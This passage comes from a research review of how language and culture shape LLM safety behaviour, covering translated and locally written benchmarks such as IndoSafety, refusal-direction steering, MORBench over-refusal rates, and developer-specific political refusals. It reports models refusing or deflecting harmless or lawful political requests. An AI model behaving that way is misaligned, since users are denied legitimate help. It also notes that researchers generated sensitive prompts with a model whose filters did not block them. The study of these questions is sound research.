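Translating the replies back into English matters less in the refusal experiments, because WildGuard only has to detect a refusal, and "I can't help with that" means much the same in any language. The judge's values are harder to separate from the result in the sentiment experiments, where GPT-4.1 judges what sounds positive. A native Javanese speaker disagreed with some of its judgements.

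### Harms that nearly everyone condemns

Defenders of translated tests can reply that B(x) and E(x) are usually the same. People almost everywhere object to murder, theft and fraud, and Curry and colleagues found in an ethnographic survey that societies overwhelmingly approve of respecting other people's property. If speakers of B agree with the English labels, a direction that follows those labels also follows their judgements. This reply is sound for such harms, although the evidence of agreement has to come from outside the translated test.

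How far it extends depends on the mix of harms. They can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Request | Probably shared | Likely to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb or for identity theft | The act is wrong | Little |
| Someone's private details | Some details should stay private | Which details |
| An ethnic stereotype | Demeaning people for their origin is wrong | Which groups people demean, and how |
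| An insult to a religion | Believers may be hurt | What counts as an insult, and whether it is a crime |
| An argument for a region's independence | Violence is wrong | Whether peaceful advocacy is acceptable |

Scottish and Québécois parties campaign legally for independence, for example, while an Indonesian safety benchmark lists support for separatism as a harm.

The shared harms can also hide the local ones when researchers compare directions. Suppose that shared harms shift a model's activity by a vector s, and local harms shift it by a vector l of the same length at right angles to s. A translated contrast set with only shared harms gives the direction s. A locally written set in which a fifth of the harms are local gives 0.8s + 0.2l. The cosine similarity between the two is

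0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97

although the translated direction contains nothing about the local harms. The similarities of at least 0.95 that Oppong and colleagues found between plain and culturally rewritten requests are therefore compatible with a real local difference. A better test would remove the translated direction and check whether the model still refuses the local requests.

### A benchmark written for Indonesia

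*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that includes both kinds of harm. About 59 per cent of its 2,514 prompts come from English safety collections. The researchers translated these and adapted them to Indonesia, replacing American social security numbers with the Indonesian NIK and "Africans" with "Papuans". The second change required a judgement about which Indonesian group faces comparable prejudice.

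The other 1,042 prompts concern risks specific to Indonesia, including ethnic stereotypes, disputed history, religious insults, supernatural claims, separatism and misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy. The researchers wrote 321 of them by hand. They generated more with Alibaba's QwQ-32B and checked the results by hand. They used QwQ-32B because the safety filters of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked the sensitive content.

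Azmi and colleagues tested ten models, using GPT-4o to answer yes-or-no questions in Indonesian about whether each reply was harmful. Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, was the least safe. They then trained it on 2,014 further prompts in formal Indonesian, each with a safe reply. The following rates of unsafe replies in formal Indonesian come from combining their counts with the number of prompts in each category.

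| Risk | Prompts | Unsafe before training (%) | Unsafe after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 74 | 22 | 0 |
| Overreliance on chatbots | 38 | 53 | 21 |
| Private or sensitive information | 86 | 42 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 125 | 31 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 61 | 28 |
| Risks specific to Indonesia | 123 | 46 | 9 |

The local risks were harder for Sailor2 than malicious uses, but easier than misinformation. Since misinformation occurs everywhere, a harm evidently doesn't have to be local to be hard for a model.

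Training in formal Indonesian also reduced unsafe replies to the local prompts from 49 to 12 per cent in Javanese and from 44 to 12 per cent in Sundanese. Judgements about local harms can thus transfer between languages when the training examples include those harms. However, GPT-4o both wrote the safe replies for training and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from Sailor2 imitating GPT-4o.

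A locally written benchmark also reflects the views of particular people. Azmi and colleagues expect models to refuse to advocate separatism and never treat supernatural phenomena as scientifically proven. A Papuan who favours independence or a follower of Kejawen, a Javanese spiritual tradition, might label some of the benchmark's prompts differently.

### Translated harms tested on local ones

Aziz and colleagues applied their method to IndoSafety, using a classifier trained mainly on requests machine-translated from English. The classifier misclassified only 2 to 3 per cent of the Indonesia-specific prompts as harmless, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of all the harmful prompts. This appears to be strong evidence that a classifier built from English harms can also recognise Indonesian ones.

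But the harmless requests in their classification tests still came from Alpaca, so the classifier could have separated the two groups by topic alone. A better comparison would use harmless questions about Indonesian subjects, such as when people usually perform Kuda Lumping, a traditional trance dance. If the classifier also labelled that question harmful, it would be detecting Indonesian religion and politics rather than harm.

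Steering was less successful on the local prompts. After the classifier recognised the harm and the method added the direction, Qwen2.5-7B still did not refuse 39 per cent of the local prompts, compared with 28 per cent of all harmful prompts. The figures were 50 and 38 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 8 and 7 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

Refusal may also be the wrong goal. When someone asks about a disputed event in Indonesian history, Azmi and colleagues want the model to explain that there are several interpretations. They rated under 5 per cent of Gemma's replies in formal and colloquial Indonesian unsafe, but Aziz and colleagues found that unsteered Gemma refused only 15 per cent of IndoSafety prompts across five language varieties. If Gemma's replies are about as safe in the other three varieties, roughly four in five replies were acceptable answers. Raising the refusal rate to 89 per cent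 would then mostly have replaced acceptable answers with refusals.

### Harmless by whose standard

The same question arises when a model refuses harmless requests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) built MORBench, a set of 8,400 prompts that look dangerous but are meant to be harmless. They had Mistral's Mixtral model write toxic prompts directly in seven languages and then rewrite them as harmless ones. An automated check removed any that were still toxic, using the same standard for every language. They then used steering vectors to choose prompts that models were especially likely to refuse.

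The percentages of these prompts that models refused were as follows.

| Model | English | Chinese | Italian | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama-2-13B | 33 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 36 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Pan and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in languages where their safety mechanisms are weaker. The Llama-2 results suggest the opposite, since these models refused far more often in English. That fits the finding that harmful requests tend to score lower in languages a model knows less well. If borderline harmless requests score lower too, fewer of them will trigger a refusal. But the prompts in different languages are not translations of one another, so the English ones may simply look more dangerous.

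A uniform standard makes the refusal rates easier to compare, but it treats every local objection as an error. One prompt is a request for a humorous picture of a well-known political figure that respects the person's rights. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B both refused, which counts as excessive caution under this standard. In a country that punishes mockery of its leaders, some people would consider the refusal prudent and others censorship.

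### Four possible sources

The judgement in a steering direction comes from the model's training as well as from the labels. In the earlier model of a refusal direction, v = h + (r − s)·f, the people who label the requests help determine h, the response to harmful content. The developer's training largely determines f, the shift towards refusing. The text on which the model learned language affects both, and much of it comes from English speakers.

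Different comparisons could isolate each source.

| Possible source | What to hold constant | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | The concepts | Whether a language shares its model with English |
| Annotators | The model and the texts | The people who label the texts |
| Developer | The request and its language | The company that trained the model |
| Training text | The model and the meaning of the request | The body of text that the wording resembles |

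Lee and colleagues collected hate speech labels from annotators in five countries. The remaining step in comparing annotators would be to compute a direction from each country's labels.

### The pull of English on emotion words

Early evidence of English influence came from smaller models. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, compared separate models for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese with XLM-R, one model shared by many languages. In each model, they measured the distances between phrases for 271 emotions, such as "I feel joy". If two models arrange the emotions alike, these distances correlate, so the models' coordinates don't need to be matched.

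| Language | Correlation with English, separate models | Correlation with English, shared model | Correlation between the language's separate model and the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

In the shared model, emotions in the other languages were arranged much more like those in English, while the English arrangement changed least. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotions to English.

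Part of the increase may be a correction rather than a distortion. A correlation of 0.06 would mean that English and Japanese emotions have almost nothing in common, but English and Korean speakers' similarity ratings correlated at 0.72. The separate models also learned from different texts, which could lower the correlations regardless of culture. The phrases in the other languages were machine-translated from English.

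Havaldar and colleagues also tested pride and shame, which psychologists have compared extensively in the United States and Japan. That research found that Americans express pride more openly and that people in Japan are more accepting of shame. Havaldar and colleagues therefore expected "I am proud" to be more positive and more intense in English than in Japanese, and "I am ashamed" to be more negative. The differences in valence were in the expected direction but slight, and "I am proud" was not more intense in English. They call the result inconclusive.

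Prompting in a language does not guarantee answers that fit its speakers' culture. When told in English that it lived in Japan and asked how it would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 answered that it would be nervous and anxious. When asked in Japanese, it described the confrontation as fun and exciting, which an annotator judged culturally inappropriate.

Newer chat models show a similar bias towards English speakers. In 2025, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched English speakers' emotion ratings better than Korean speakers', even when prompted in Korean, though the study did not retest pride and shame.

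### Political refusals and the developer

Political questions make it easier to distinguish a developer's rules from the judgements of a language community. If refusals followed the community's judgements, models from different countries should refuse similar questions when prompted in the same language.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures. The requests were in the six official languages of the United Nations, though not every model supported all six. Only 3.3 per cent of the replies were refusals, but the languages with more refusals differed by developer. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused especially often in Russian. Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral refused most in Arabic.

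Refusal rates also depended on who the question was about. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China, and the Russian models refused more often when asked about people born in Russia. With its default safety filters, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Unlike these models, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss figures from its own country, China, though it often left out information that most other models included.

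Some of these refusals could not appear in a steering direction. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned an error, and the Russian models often gave identical stock replies. Noels and colleagues attribute both to filters outside the language model. Removing a direction from the residual stream would leave such a filter in place. Other refusals may only mean that the model did not recognise the person.

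A more controlled experiment changed only the place in a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Each had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. In one request, Beijing and Shanghai became Washington and Atlanta, or the fictional Kingsport and Fairhaven.

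Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. The main experiment was in English, so the language of the prompt cannot explain the difference. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed action supported the government. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese censorship targets collective action more than criticism.

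Comparing developers directly gave a weaker result. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But about 17 of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models Chinese and four American would produce a difference at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the estimate to −0.9 points. The comparison within each model is more convincing because the same model receives all three versions.

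Liu and colleagues also found the gap between places in open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which was also used in the refusal-direction experiments. So at least some of these political boundaries seem to be in the weights, where a steering direction could capture them. A Qwen refusal direction may combine widely shared objections to bombs with much more local objections to organising a petition in Beijing.

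Language still affects the form of the response. In Chinese, the models more often deflected the request instead of refusing it outright. A test that counted only explicit refusals would record this as weaker control, although the user received no help.

### Training text is not a community's opinion

Even the difference between China and other places does not prove that developers deliberately wrote such rules. Liu and colleagues say it could come from training text, later safety training, explicit policies or a combination of these. The text used to train language models includes Chinese state media, and models can learn its favourable portrayal of institutions and leaders.

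Comparing the two Chinese scripts can separate the influence of the training text from that of the developer and the language. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, which found that even Western models avoided topics prohibited in China when prompted in simplified characters, but not when prompted in traditional ones.

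Censorship is a more plausible explanation for a difference between two scripts for the same language than a Western developer's rules, which are unlikely to cause one. If censorship has removed certain subjects from much of the text in simplified characters, the model would reproduce what people could publish, which may differ greatly from what they believe. A direction computed from native Chinese text could have the same problem, even without any English text or translation.

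Researchers could test this by writing the same set of Chinese requests in both simplified and traditional characters and computing a refusal direction from each version. The wording and labels would stay almost unchanged. If the two directions differed more than directions computed from two random samples in the same script, the difference would probably come from the text the model learned each script from.
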